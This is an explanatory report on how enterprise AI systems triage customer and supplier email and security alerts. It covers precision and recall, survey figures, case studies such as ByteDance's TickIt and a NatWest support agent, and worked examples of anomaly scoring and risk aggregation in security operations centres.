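# Enterprise AI for processing correspondence and for cyber-defence: how the systems decide and how people oversee them

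## What these systems do and the terms needed to judge them

Companies use artificial intelligence to process correspondence and to defend their computer networks. Correspondence software reads messages from customers and suppliers, sorts them by subject and urgency, and then passes each one to a member of staff, answers it or files it. Security software monitors the company's machines and network for activity that may belong to an attack, and either alerts an analyst or blocks the activity itself. Different departments buy and run the two kinds of system, but both address the same problem. No company has enough staff to check every message or every event on its network, and very few of them matter.

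The example here is an invented company that distributes spare parts for industrial machinery. It receives 10,000 messages a day, including order queries, invoices, complaints, newsletters and job applications. Of these, 100 are urgent, meaning that a day's delay would do real harm. One might come from a factory whose production line will stop at noon unless a part arrives, and another from a supplier recalling a faulty valve. The company's network also records 1,000,000 events a day. An event is a single entry in a log, such as a login or a connection between two machines. Ten of these events belong to an attack.

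### From input to feedback

A customer who has already written twice sends a message saying that the pump seals are the wrong size. The software processes the text along with any company records on the sender, such as open orders and earlier complaints. It then computes a confidence score, which measures the system's certainty in a verdict. Here the score for "urgent" is 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because this is above the company's threshold of 0.60, the software escalates the message, meaning that it sends it to a person for further work. At a score of 0.20, the software would have sent the message to the ordinary queue, or it might have sent a standard reply and closed the case, ending it with no further work.

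On the network, the input is an event or a short series of events. For example, someone logs in at 3.10 a.m. with an accounts clerk's password, from a country where the company has no staff, and starts copying 4,000 files. A detection tool scores the sequence and, because the score is above its threshold, raises an alert, which is a notice that some activity may be an attack. Like the message, the alert is now a case awaiting a decision. In both settings, triage means deciding which cases need attention, how soon and from whom. An analyst or a second piece of software may close the alert, escalate it, or act on it, for instance by cutting the clerk's laptop off from the network. Companies can set a separate threshold for each outcome, and have good reason to set the highest one for actions that software takes without human approval.

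It matters when the scoring happens. Microsoft sells an email classifier for its customer-service software, Dynamics 365, that runs before a support ticket is opened. An administrator names and describes categories, such as billing or marketing, and the classifier tags incoming emails with them. Rules then open tickets only for the categories the administrator has chosen. The older arrangement opened a ticket for every email to a monitored mailbox, began counting the promised response time and assigned someone to the ticket. Administrators can test the categories on their own past emails before they switch the classifier on. This testing is worthwhile because a complaint that the classifier mislabels as marketing may never enter a queue, and staff would then have no reason to look for it.

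After the software makes a decision, staff move misrouted messages to the right queue, and analysts mark alerts as attacks or as harmless. The company uses these corrections to retrain the software or to move the threshold. The corrections cover far more false alarms than wrongly closed cases, because people see the cases that the software escalates. They find out about a wrongly closed case only if the customer writes again or the attacker does visible damage.

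### The service desk and the security operations centre

Staff at a service desk work from queues. Each queue holds the open tickets on one subject, such as returns, sorted by priority and by the time left before the company's promised response is due. First-line staff answer what they can and pass the rest to specialists, who may need help from an engineer or a lawyer.

The counterpart in security is the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. Many SOCs divide their analysts into tiers. Tier 1 triages alerts and closes most of them. Tier 2 investigates what tier 1 escalates, establishes what the attacker reached and contains the damage. Tier 3 takes the hardest cases, hunts for intruders that no tool has flagged and writes new detection rules. In a small company two people may do all of this. The first person to see an alert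 may not work for the company. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, an annual survey by the training organisation SANS Institute, reports that SOCs often hand monitoring to an outside firm, which covers the nights or does first-line triage and escalates to the client's staff.

Analysts search for evidence in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, a central store of logs from laptops, servers, firewalls and login systems. They can use it to find out, for example, where else the clerk's account logged in last night. The SIEM also applies rules to incoming logs and raises alerts. When Crowley asked what triggers a response, 86% of respondents named alerts from endpoint security, the software that guards individual laptops and servers. Automated SIEM alerts came next at 78%, just ahead of reports from users at 77%.

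A SIEM is useful only to the extent that people can find data in it. In the SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025), 42% of SOCs put all incoming data into the SIEM, often with no plan for retrieving it. Software that searches the SIEM to check an alert has the same difficulty finding data.

*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. When software wrongly closes an alert, the result is the same as if nobody had opened it. The fair comparison for automated triage is therefore a team that already leaves many alerts uninvestigated. An analyst who reads every alert carefully is a much harder standard, which many SOCs do not meet today.

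### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose that the example company's classifier flags 300 of the day's 10,000 messages as urgent, and that 90 of those really are.

| | Truly urgent | Truly routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as urgent | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Passed as routine | 10 | 9,690 | 9,700 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 210 routine messages in the top row are false positives, harmless cases that the software flagged as serious. The 10 urgent messages in the row below are false negatives, serious cases that it passed as harmless. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly serious, here 90 out of 300, or 30%. Recall is the share of serious cases that the software flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly serious, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.

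Low precision wastes staff time, since seven of every ten messages marked urgent are routine, and customers wait longer when low recall leaves their urgent messages unmarked. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide to either problem. The classifier in the table gets 9,780 verdicts right, which is 97.8%, but a program that marked every message as routine would reach 99% while missing every urgent one.

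The same definitions apply to the network, where the base rate is 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001%, and even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are hostile events. Recall there can depend on whether one counts events or intrusions, because all 10 hostile events may belong to one intrusion. A tool that flags just one of them has a recall of 10% by events, but if an analyst follows up the lead and uncovers the rest, the company has caught 100% of the intrusions.

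In practice, nobody can fill in the whole table. Precision is easy to measure because staff read the 300 flagged messages anyway and can count the urgent ones. Recall depends on the 10 urgent messages the software missed, which are among the 9,700 it passed as routine. A supervisor who reads 500 of those 9,700 at random has about a 60% chance of finding no urgent message. To estimate recall, a company needs a far larger sample or a test set in which people have already labelled every case. If it uses a test set, it has to hope that the set resembles its live traffic.

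### From keyword rules to agents

The earliest systems of both kinds ran on rules that people wrote. A message containing "invoice" went to accounts, and a file containing a signature, a byte pattern from known malware, set off an alarm. Anyone could read such a rule and see why it fired, but the rules missed customers who wrote "my bill" and new attacks that had no signature yet. Classifiers replaced many of the rules. These are programs that learn how to weight words or network features from thousands of past examples that people have labelled. Security teams also added models of normal activity. Large language models, which can read and write free text, came next, followed by agents, which are language models that can use tools, such as a search of the SIEM or of the order records, and choose their next step from what they find. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal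 and colleagues, 2026) contrasts classical monitoring, which checks predefined data streams against fixed thresholds and rules, with agents that keep context from one event to the next, fetch further logs and widen the search to related users and machines. It sets out five levels of autonomy, from fixed outputs for fixed inputs up to continuous planning, acting and learning, and rates the security risk higher at each level because the behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit. The older methods are still in use, and a company may well run signatures, a classifier and an agent one after another on the same stream.

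### How widely companies use them

In security operations, 79% of Crowley's 444 respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% of all respondents have made them part of a defined workflow. The 79% includes analysts who paste an alert into a chatbot, so the 36% is a better guide to how many SOCs run AI triage as an organised process, though it also includes tools used for other jobs. Both figures are probably too high, because vendors sponsor the survey and the largest group of respondents works in the cybersecurity industry. Lack of trust seems to be part of what holds integration back. In a separate SANS survey of security teams, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*, trust in AI decisions was the top barrier to integration, at 40%.

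The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed financial firms about both uses for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It found that 27% had fully deployed AI in customer support and another 46% were piloting or developing it. For cybersecurity the figures were 19% and 29%. Fintechs, the younger firms that build financial services around software, lead traditional institutions in customer support by 82% to 67%, but the two groups are nearly level in cybersecurity, at 54% and 53%. The cybersecurity total of 48% is far below Crowley's 79%, and differences between the samples may explain much of the gap. Crowley polled people who already work in security monitoring, whereas over a third of the firms in the Cambridge sample have fewer than 50 staff and may have no SOC.

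Spending on AI for correspondence is rising quickly. Gartner (2026), an analyst firm, surveyed 199 customer-service leaders in April and May and found AI spending up 38% while their overall budgets grew by 2%. But in another survey, Gartner (2026) found customers' use of company chatbots statistically unchanged since 2022. That measure excludes software that sorts mail, which customers never knowingly use.

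Official statistics cover AI of every kind, so they give only a background level of use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of US firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment, based on about 117,000 responses and a response rate of around 10%. Among the adopters, 41% use AI in their IT function. In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with 10 or more employees used at least one AI technology, as did 49% of those with 250 or more. The official figure closest to correspondence processing is from the European Union's statistics agency, which found that 11.8% of EU businesses with 10 or more employees used AI to analyse written language in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

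*AI Adoption Research*, a UK government survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 84% of AI-using businesses reported at least some human input or checking of AI outputs. 67% called it significant, and 2% reported none. Interviews ran from February to May 2025, when only 7% of adopters used agents. "Checking" can mean anything from reading every reply before it is sent to glancing at a few afterwards.

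Whether such checking protects anyone depends on what errors the systems make and whether a person looking at the case would notice them. It also depends on whether a person can intervene before the software acts, while its action is still reversible, or only after a customer has complained or an attacker has stolen files. Accountability for a wrong decision could fall on the employee who accepted it, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) or the vendor that supplied the system. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reporting on the Cambridge survey, found that 38% of financial regulators would place primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with only 18% of the industry. The industry's most common answer, at 35%, was to decide case by case.

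## How a customer or supplier message is classified and routed

Two emails reach the spare-parts company on a Tuesday morning. One is the complaint about pump seals, from a customer writing for the third time. The customer says the seals on order 58213 measure 40 mm instead of 45 mm, the pump has been idle since Friday, and they want replacements or a refund of £1,240. The other email is from a valve supplier, who asks the company to pay all future invoices into a new bank account.

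### From raw text to a queue

The software first cleans the email by removing material such as formatting code, quoted copies of earlier messages, the signature and any legal footer. If the quoted copy of the original order stayed in, the software could be more likely to classify the complaint under "orders". But cleaning can remove evidence. According to Enate's *Email Classification*, the documentation for a commercial tool, that tool processes the subject and body and leaves out signatures and footers. The valve supplier's signature may hold the company number and telephone number that accounts staff would want to compare with their records.

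Next the software assigns each message a category from a fixed list, here "returns" and "supplier account changes". It also extracts names, numbers and amounts into labelled fields. From the complaint it takes the order number, the two sizes and the £1,240, which it has to record as a refund claim, not an unpaid bill. From the supplier's email it takes the supplier's name, the new account number and the date of the change. Ordinary software can check some of these fields, for example by looking up whether order 58213 exists and belongs to this sender. An international bank account number includes two check digits, so simple arithmetic can detect most misread characters, but it cannot show whose account it is.

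The software then assesses urgency and attaches a confidence score to its results. Routing rules combine these results, so an urgent return worth more than £1,000 might go to a senior member of the returns desk. In Enate's tool, an employee confirms or changes any category whose score is below the company's threshold. Administrators can set the threshold as high as 110%, which no score can reach, so a cautious company can start by having employees check every category the software suggests. The supplier's email might well score 0.97, which indicates near certainty that the sender is asking for a change of bank details but doesn't measure whether the request is genuine.

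The last step is to draft a reply. The system usually searches past cases for similar problems and puts the best matches into a language model's prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Task Automation in Manufacturing Services* (Wulf and Meierhofer, 2025) describes an early prototype built from 15 technical requests, using models that are now several generations old. When the search was run on reworded versions of the requests, the best match always came from the right case, but when it returned three passages, only 87% of them did. The prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if the passages did not help. For the pump seals, an employee would still check the stock before promising replacements, unless the company lets the software send replies without approval. The draft to the valve supplier should only acknowledge the email.

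### Trained classifiers and language models

One common type of trained classifier counts the words and two-word phrases in a message, gives extra weight to those that are rare in the company's archive of sorted mail, and adds up a score for each category. The phrase "wrong size", for example, raises the score for returns. To convert the scores into probabilities, the software raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If the complaint scores 2.0 for returns, 0.5 for orders and −0.5 for invoices, the three results are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.61. The probability for returns is then 7.39 / 9.65, or 0.77, which the software uses as the confidence score.

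A language model doesn't need such an archive. The company writes a prompt that lists the allowed categories and asks for structured output, a short record with named fields that other software can process. One request can fill in the category, order number, amount and urgency together, though this may reduce quality. Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Argo*, a system for labelling business email that Microsoft staff helped to build. They found that small language models did 15–20% worse on a combined measure of precision and recall when they assigned all the labels at once. The study compared their labels with those of a larger model, GPT-4.1, so the test measures agreement with that model and not with people.

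Confidence is harder to obtain from a language model. The simplest way is to ask the model to include a number in the record. In Gupta's *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples of each category, reported a confidence of 1.000 for all 1,000 tickets but classified only 46% of them correctly. Gupta could correct the number to 0.48, which is about right on average, but it was still the same for every ticket and so didn't help in choosing which ones a person should check. Ray and colleagues instead calculated confidence from the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer. Another small model in Gupta's test often began with a polite introductory sentence, ran out of its permitted length and returned no usable record for 15% of tickets.

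Gupta found that the best trained classifier put 87.9% of the tickets in the right one of eight categories, while the best of four prompted language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 47.7% right. But the comparison favoured the classifiers, which had learned from 33,486 labelled tickets. The language models, all of them small or cheap, received at most 24 examples and category names such as "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project" without definitions. *Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) found a much smaller gap in a test on 231 emails from one person's inbox, in which every model received a one-line definition of each type of message. A classifier trained on about 200 of the emails got 79% right and the language model Gemma 4 got 74%, a difference that could be due to chance.

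Category definitions seem to explain part of this. One hosted model that Lucca tested assigned 28% of emails to the correct project out of 18 when given only the project names, and 68% when also given a one-line description of each. Enate's tool gives its model only the category names, and the company advises customers to choose names that a new employee would understand. Microsoft's Dynamics 365 classifier also takes a description, which is the better design on Lucca's evidence. Neither Enate's nor Microsoft's product page gives an accuracy figure. *TeleDoCTR* (2026) describes a system for telecoms faults that falls between the two methods, using a language model fine-tuned on past tickets to write the name of the responsible team.

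The ranking reverses for the most serious errors, which are ignoring emails that need a reply or a task. Of the 68 such emails in Lucca's inbox, the trained classifier ignored 12 and Gemma 4 ignored 3. But 19 of the 24 tasks Gemma 4 created were unnecessary.

Gupta and Lucca are independent researchers with no correspondence product to sell, but Gupta used employees' IT tickets and Lucca used a single personal inbox, so neither result transfers directly to a company's customer mail. Lucca's most useful finding for a company may be that his own software had mislabelled most of the sampled emails, which nobody knew until he counted. Its stored labels, which came from keyword rules and an earlier language model, were right for 28% of the sample, whereas labelling every email with the most common type would have been right for 57%.

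### Four grounds for priority

Besides category and urgency, a company can rank messages by sentiment (the emotional tone of the writing) and customer value (what the sender's business is worth to the company). These four criteria can imply different priorities for the same message, as these invented messages show.

| Message | Category | Harm from a day's delay | Tone | Yearly sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
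| "Thank you for the quick delivery. Two of the relief valves opened late in yesterday's test. When you have a moment, could you tell us if they are safe? We restart the boiler tomorrow." | Technical query | Possible explosion | Warm | £3,000 |
| Third message about the wrong pump seals | Returns | Another day without the pump | Irritated | £40,000 |
| "Your website is a DISGRACE. I have tried to reset my password FOUR times." | Account access | Slight | Furious | £900 |
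| Request for the new catalogue | Sales | None | Neutral | £600,000 |

Ranking messages by sentiment, angriest first, puts the message about the password at the top and the one about the relief valves last. Ranking by customer value puts the message about the catalogue first. Ranking by category doesn't help much either, because most technical queries can wait. The message about the relief valves comes first only if the software estimates what will happen if nobody answers by tomorrow. Sentiment and customer value still matter, because an angry customer may leave and a large one may have a contract that promises a reply within four hours. But if the software combines everything into a single score, a customer's £600,000 of yearly sales can outweigh an urgent problem with a boiler. A company can avoid this by ranking on urgency first and using the other criteria to break ties.

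Urgency is also the hardest of these to judge from text. In Lucca's inbox, the best system judged it correctly for 74% of emails, barely better than the 70% it would have got by labelling every email "low". The right label can also be unclear to people. Two annotators labelled 60 of the emails without seeing Lucca's labels, and they agreed with him on which ones needed a reply barely more often than they would have by chance.

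### TickIt, ByteDance's escalation system

Misleading tone has caused errors in at least one working system. *TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, began using in August 2024 on the support desk of its cloud-computing platform, Volcano Engine. Customers open a ticket and then chat with a support analyst. TickIt monitors the chat and decides whether to alert someone else, such as an on-call engineer or a customer manager.

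ByteDance's own language model, Doubao, decides in a single answer whether to escalate a ticket and which team should receive it, whereas many earlier systems decided only whether to escalate. The prompt gives the model the role of a meticulous expert on the platform, lists the types of ticket, provides a few examples, and requires step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer in a fixed format. The types include system failure, customer complaint and asset loss, and each belongs to a particular team. Any other ticket is classified as "Others" and needs no escalation.

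Customers often leave the important detail out of their first message, so TickIt analyses the ticket again as the conversation goes on. Between messages a ticket is "active", and new dialogue moves it to "analysing". If the model classifies the ticket as "Others", it returns to "active". Any other classification makes it "pending" while TickIt checks whether another customer has already reported the same problem. If the problem is new, the ticket becomes "escalated" and triggers an alert. Otherwise, TickIt links the ticket to the earlier one and sends no second alert. Once the customer closes a ticket, TickIt drops it from the pool.

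For the duplicate check, the model summarises the problem and names the product concerned. A second model turns the summary into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. TickIt then compares the new vector v with the vector w of each escalated ticket by their cosine similarity:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The numerator multiplies the matching entries and adds the products, and the denominator multiplies the two vectors' lengths. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. ByteDance set the threshold at 0.88, so TickIt would link two tickets with these vectors. The model then rewrites the earlier ticket's summary to cover what the linked tickets have in common. On ByteDance's labelled tickets, this check had a precision of 93% and a recall of 85%. The check can go wrong when two different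 faults produce the same symptoms, because engineers may then hear of only one fault.

Each alert has buttons to approve or reject it and a link to the chat. If an analyst follows the link without pressing either button, that counts as approval. ByteDance used this feedback to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. For rejected alerts, the team had a corrected category but no reasoning to support it. They gave the model the corrected category and had it write reasoning that led there, three times per ticket for variety.

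From August to December 2024, TickIt processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012 of them. Analysts rated 472 of these escalations and approved of about 81%. Liu and colleagues kept the 160 rated tickets from November and December as a test set. With its prompt alone, the model had a precision of 81.7% and a recall of 82.1%. Fine-tuning raised recall to 91.2% and left precision almost unchanged at 81.8%. The best of the older methods, a small neural network working from vectors, had a precision of 75.3% and a recall of 85.6%.

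The recall figure is less informative than it appears, because the test set contained only tickets that TickIt had already escalated and none of the 18,054 that it had not. If about 81% of the test tickets deserved escalation, as with the rated tickets overall, a program that escalated every test ticket would have matched the fine-tuned model's precision and reached 100% recall.

ByteDance's staff produced all of these figures, so they need caution, as do two others. The staff report that problems escalated by TickIt took 39% less time to resolve than those analysts escalated by hand, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of problem. They also estimate that TickIt saves ten person-days per day, assuming that each ticket review takes one minute. The platform received about 130 new tickets a day, which one person could review in little more than two hours. The saving would approach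 ten person-days only if, before TickIt, analysts reviewed the ticket again after each of the roughly 4,300 daily messages, which is unlikely.

The paper reports that customers who exaggerated their problems set off needless escalations, and that TickIt could overlook serious problems that customers described blandly. A polite note about relief valves could be overlooked in the same way. Other errors arose when customers did not name the product. For example, "Multiple instances have encountered errors" may signal an emergency if the instances are rented graphics processors, but often means only that a few retries failed if they are overnight data jobs. TickIt's prompt for summaries therefore asks for the product's name.

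### An agent that questions customers in distress

Unlike TickIt, which has to wait for a customer to supply a missing detail, a chat agent built by researchers at the British bank NatWest asks for it. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, which is for people who report a payment problem. It distinguishes between fraud, where someone else made the payment, a scam, where a criminal tricked the customer into making it, and a dispute with a seller. Different specialist teams handle these cases, and a customer who writes "my money is gone" could belong with any of them. The agent asks targeted questions, summarises the facts and then picks one of the three labels or "inconclusive". It runs on commercial language models with the bank's policies written into the prompt. A second agent watches for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to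 stop, and directs those customers to another channel, such as a specialist phone line.

Most of the evidence comes from about 3,000 test cases in which language models played the callers, using transcripts of past phone calls and the case records. Classification accuracy was 20.0% to 30.6% higher than with the bank's old telephone menu, depending on the model. When the bank's own specialists played the customer, the gain was 16.0%. The paper does not give the old menu's accuracy. For the agent, it reports only that the main measures, including accuracy, exceeded 75–80%, so perhaps one case in five still gets the wrong label.

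Atreya and colleagues describe the agent as deployed, but they report no results from live customers and discuss what a production launch may require. Simulated callers answer from a complete case record, while real callers may be panicking or may still believe the scammer's story. The team used another language model to grade conversations. Its grades matched those of human testers 79–92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. Automated tests are therefore least reliable for judging how the agent treats upset customers, which is a large part of its job.

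### Supplier mail

If the software sends a complaint to the wrong desk, someone can forward it, but errors in processing supplier mail can go directly into the company's accounts. When an invoice arrives, the software extracts the supplier, order number, amount and due date and enters them in the accounts system, which may then schedule the payment.

Checking such mail against company records gives better protection than a confidence score. The standard control compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's note of what arrived. Suppose the company ordered and received 400 valves at £12.50 each, a total of £5,000, and the software records an invoice for £6,000. The totals differ, so the system holds the payment and sends the case to a buyer. This check catches the error whether the supplier charged too much or the software misread the figure. Messages about orders and disputes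 also have direct effects. A confirmation with a later delivery date changes the stock plan, and a supplier's objection to a deduction should put the disputed sum on hold while the rest stays payable.

Duplicate detection also has to work differently for invoices, because the invoice number is a better guide than similarity of meaning. Two monthly invoices from one supplier may have almost identical wording, and a check like TickIt's would probably link them, but the company owes both. If the supplier sends one invoice twice with different covering notes, the company should pay it only once.

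The request to change bank details has no purchase order to match, and such requests are a common tactic in payment fraud. It should go to whoever maintains the supplier records, who can call the supplier on the number already on file. The company's contact records are also the best source for who a sender is supposed to be. Where Lucca's inbox held another email from the same address, copying the sender's relationship to the owner from that contact was right 98.6% of the time. A language model working from the text alone was right 60% of the time across all the emails. But a known address does not prove that the usual person is writing, because a criminal may have taken over the mailbox. Only 8 of the 231 emails came from suppliers, and the tests by Gupta, ByteDance and NatWest did not cover supplier mail, so a company that plans to automate its invoices should not take reassurance from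 any of these accuracy figures.

### When senders also write with AI

Customers increasingly use language models to write their complaints, which makes the complaints longer. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report, cites an association of British local-government lawyers as saying that most complaints have grown to ten times their former length. The longest known complaint ran to about 200 pages. Lucca's test cut each email off at 1,500 characters, about 250 words, and a classifier with a similar limit would miss a safety problem on page 40. Some public bodies now set word limits or require a form. Wiltshire Council is considering AI summaries of long emails, in which case the summary would determine which facts reach staff.

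The number of messages is also rising, though it is hard to say how much of this is due to AI. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports 84 cases in 11 countries in which public bodies or credible observers blame AI for a surge in requests. In the United States, complaints about credit reporting to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose 182% above the monthly average of the two previous years, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The bureau blames credit repair firms as well as language models. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) likewise attributes a rise in British property complaints partly to housing reform and greater awareness of rights.

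AI also changes the tone of a message, which makes sentiment an even poorer guide to priority. Couch-Friedman (2026), a columnist who takes up travellers' disputes, finds in *Using AI to write complaint letters* that AI-written letters sound like aggressive legal briefs, sometimes cite nonexistent laws and often get no answer. There is better evidence that AI helps people who complain. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints about US financial firms from 2015 to 2024 and estimated that writing with a language model raised the chance of a favourable outcome by 6.9 percentage points. The results may differ because people who turn to a columnist have usually failed already. Shin and colleagues also found that consumers who were otherwise likely to do badly were more likely to use a language model, so a company that gave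 AI-sounding messages a lower priority would put those customers at a further disadvantage.

Duplicate checks can catch one person who sends the same AI-generated complaint fifty times. But if fifty customers use the same AI tool to report fifty separate faults, the checks may link their similar messages, and staff would then investigate only one of the faults.

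## How a cyber-defence system decides that activity is abnormal

A message classifier can learn from thousands of past messages that people have sorted. Security teams seldom have that much data, because labelled examples of attacks are scarce, delayed and often incomplete (Xu et al., 2026, *GESR*). Many security tools therefore learn from ordinary activity instead. They build a statistical picture of what each user and machine normally does and flag whatever departs from it. This can catch an attack that nobody has described before, but it also flags a lot of activity that is merely new.

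### Anomalies, attacks and benign triggers

An anomaly is activity that differs by more than a set amount from what the software has learned is normal, whether or not it is harmful or malicious. The software describes the activity by a list of measurements x, estimates their probability p(x) from past activity, and flags the activity if −log p(x) is above a threshold. The result depends on what the software measures, which past activity it learned from and where the company sets the threshold. A 400 MB upload at night may be an anomaly for an accounts clerk's laptop but routine for a backup server.

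An attack is a deliberate attempt to get into a system, or do damage there, without permission. In a policy breach, an employee breaks the company's rules, with or without malice. A benign trigger is an alert that fired correctly on activity with a legitimate explanation. All three can involve usual or unusual activity.

| | Unusual for this user or device | Usual for this user or device |
|---|---|---|
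| Attack | Someone uses the clerk's password from abroad at 3.10 a.m. to copy 4,000 files | Someone uses the clerk's password in office hours to read the invoices she reads every day |
| Policy breach | An engineer sends drawings to a private file-sharing account for the first time | The sales team shares one password, as it has for years |
| Benign trigger | IT staff run an approved scan of every machine for the first time | A rule fires daily on an outdated program that an old machine still needs |

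An anomaly detector would miss everything in the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, it would flag both the theft and the approved scan. The scan alert is a false positive if the company is counting attacks, but more precise measurement would not prevent it, because the scan was unusual. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) note in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that analysts can dismiss such an alert only after checking the local context.

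Benign triggers are common with older methods too. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied four years of rule-based network alerts at an American supercomputing centre. They classed 49% of the alerts as benign triggers and at least 27% as failed attacks, and could link only 0.01% to successful attacks. The network alerts did not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period. The centre keeps part of its network open to outside researchers, so the proportions may well differ in an ordinary company.

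### Denning's model

The case for looking for anomalies goes back to *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International. She hypothesised that exploiting a weakness in a computer system involves using it abnormally, so abnormal use can reveal the attack. A person with a stolen password will probably log in at different hours from its owner and open different files. Someone guessing passwords will cause an unusual number of failed logins.

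In Denning's model, the computer records who did what to which file or program, when they did it, and how much computing capacity it used. From these records the software builds a profile of each user's normal behaviour, using counts of events, the time between them and the resources they consume. It compares each new record with the profile and writes an anomaly record if the two differ too much. Rules then determine the response, such as warning a security officer.

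Denning proposed several tests for the comparison. The simplest is a fixed limit, such as ten failed logins. Others measure the distance from the user's average, combine several measurements, or estimate how likely one event is to follow another. Current products use later versions of all these tests. Denning left open whether anyone could separate anomalies caused by intruders from those with other causes, and the dispute over her approach has largely been about that question.

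### Scoring a night-time upload

Suppose the clerk's laptop uploads 400 MB to a file-sharing site during the 3.10 a.m. session. The software first needs measurements, called features, to judge the activity. These might include the volume uploaded, the hour, the country of the login and whether the laptop has contacted this site before.

A poor choice of features can hide an attack completely. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared detection methods in a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Baselines that ignored the hour of day raised alerts on nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 abnormal surges in copying between sites. Canale then gave each account and database table a separate baseline for each hour, and each copying route its own baseline. These baselines caught 29 of 39 bulk data thefts without adding any false alarms,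 although he designed them after seeing which attacks had escaped.

Next the software learns a baseline for each feature. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, which documents a component of its SIEM, Sentinel, describes comparing a user with their own history, their peers and the whole organisation. Microsoft gives a learning period of 10 days to six months, and the software keeps recalculating who counts as a peer. Comparison with peers is useful when a new employee has no history, or when a long-serving employee's behaviour has always been unusual.

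To score the upload against the laptop's own history, the software can compute a z-score, which is the distance from the average in standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread). If the laptop normally uploads 40 MB between midnight and 6 a.m., with a standard deviation of 20 MB, then

z = (400 − 40) / 20 = 18.

Upload volumes don't follow a bell curve, because an occasional very large upload is normal. A score of 18 therefore can't be treated as practically impossible, as it would be under a bell curve. Denning's paper used a more cautious rule, Chebyshev's inequality. Under this rule, the chance of a value k or more standard deviations from the average is at most 1/k², whatever the shape of the distribution. For k = 18, that is 1/324, or about 0.3%. A company with 650 laptops could therefore see up to two such uploads on an average night with no intruder.

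Comparison with peers raises another difficulty, because one unusual colleague can distort the average. Suppose seven other clerks' laptops uploaded 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 900 MB that night. The mean is 151 MB and the standard deviation about 306 MB, so the 400 MB upload gets a z-score of just 0.8 and looks ordinary. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) suggests a version that resists this, with the median in place of the mean and the median absolute deviation (MAD) in place of the standard deviation:

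z = (m − median) / (1.4826 × MAD + ε)

Here m is the value being scored, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable with an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. The median of the seven uploads is 30 MB. Their distances from it are 30, 20, 10, 0, 10, 30 and 870 MB, and the median of those distances is 20 MB. The clerk's upload is 370 MB above the median, so its score is 370 / 29.65, or 12.5. The colleague's 900 MB upload no longer hides the clerk's, and it now gets a score of 29.

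Products usually convert such results to a simpler scale. Microsoft gives each activity an investigation priority from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most abnormal. The name is a little misleading because the score reflects how improbable the activity is for that user, not how much damage it could do.

### Combining weak signals

A large upload alone may not justify waking an analyst, but a large upload, a strange hour and a new country together might. Splunk, another SIEM vendor, adds such findings to a running risk score for each user or device. Canale's paper gives a formula for one way to do this. Each signal starts with a score s, which the software reduces if the rule behind it fires often:

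w = s / (1 + f/10)

where f is the number of times the rule fires per day. A signal with a score of 0.6 from a rule that fires five times a day gets a weight of 0.4, whereas the same score from a rule that fires fifty times a day gets only 0.1. The software then updates the user's risk r with each new signal:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

If the hour, the country and the upload each have a weight of 0.4, the risk rises from 0 to 0.4, then 0.64 and 0.78. Canale's system raises an alert at 0.7 if there are at least two signals or one strong one. In the simulation, reducing the weight of frequent signals cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day and left recall unchanged at 62%.

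The formula treats the signals as independent evidence, which they often aren't. A clerk who flies to a trade fair in Singapore will log in from a new country, at an unusual hour and over an unfamiliar network, so all three signals have the same innocent cause.

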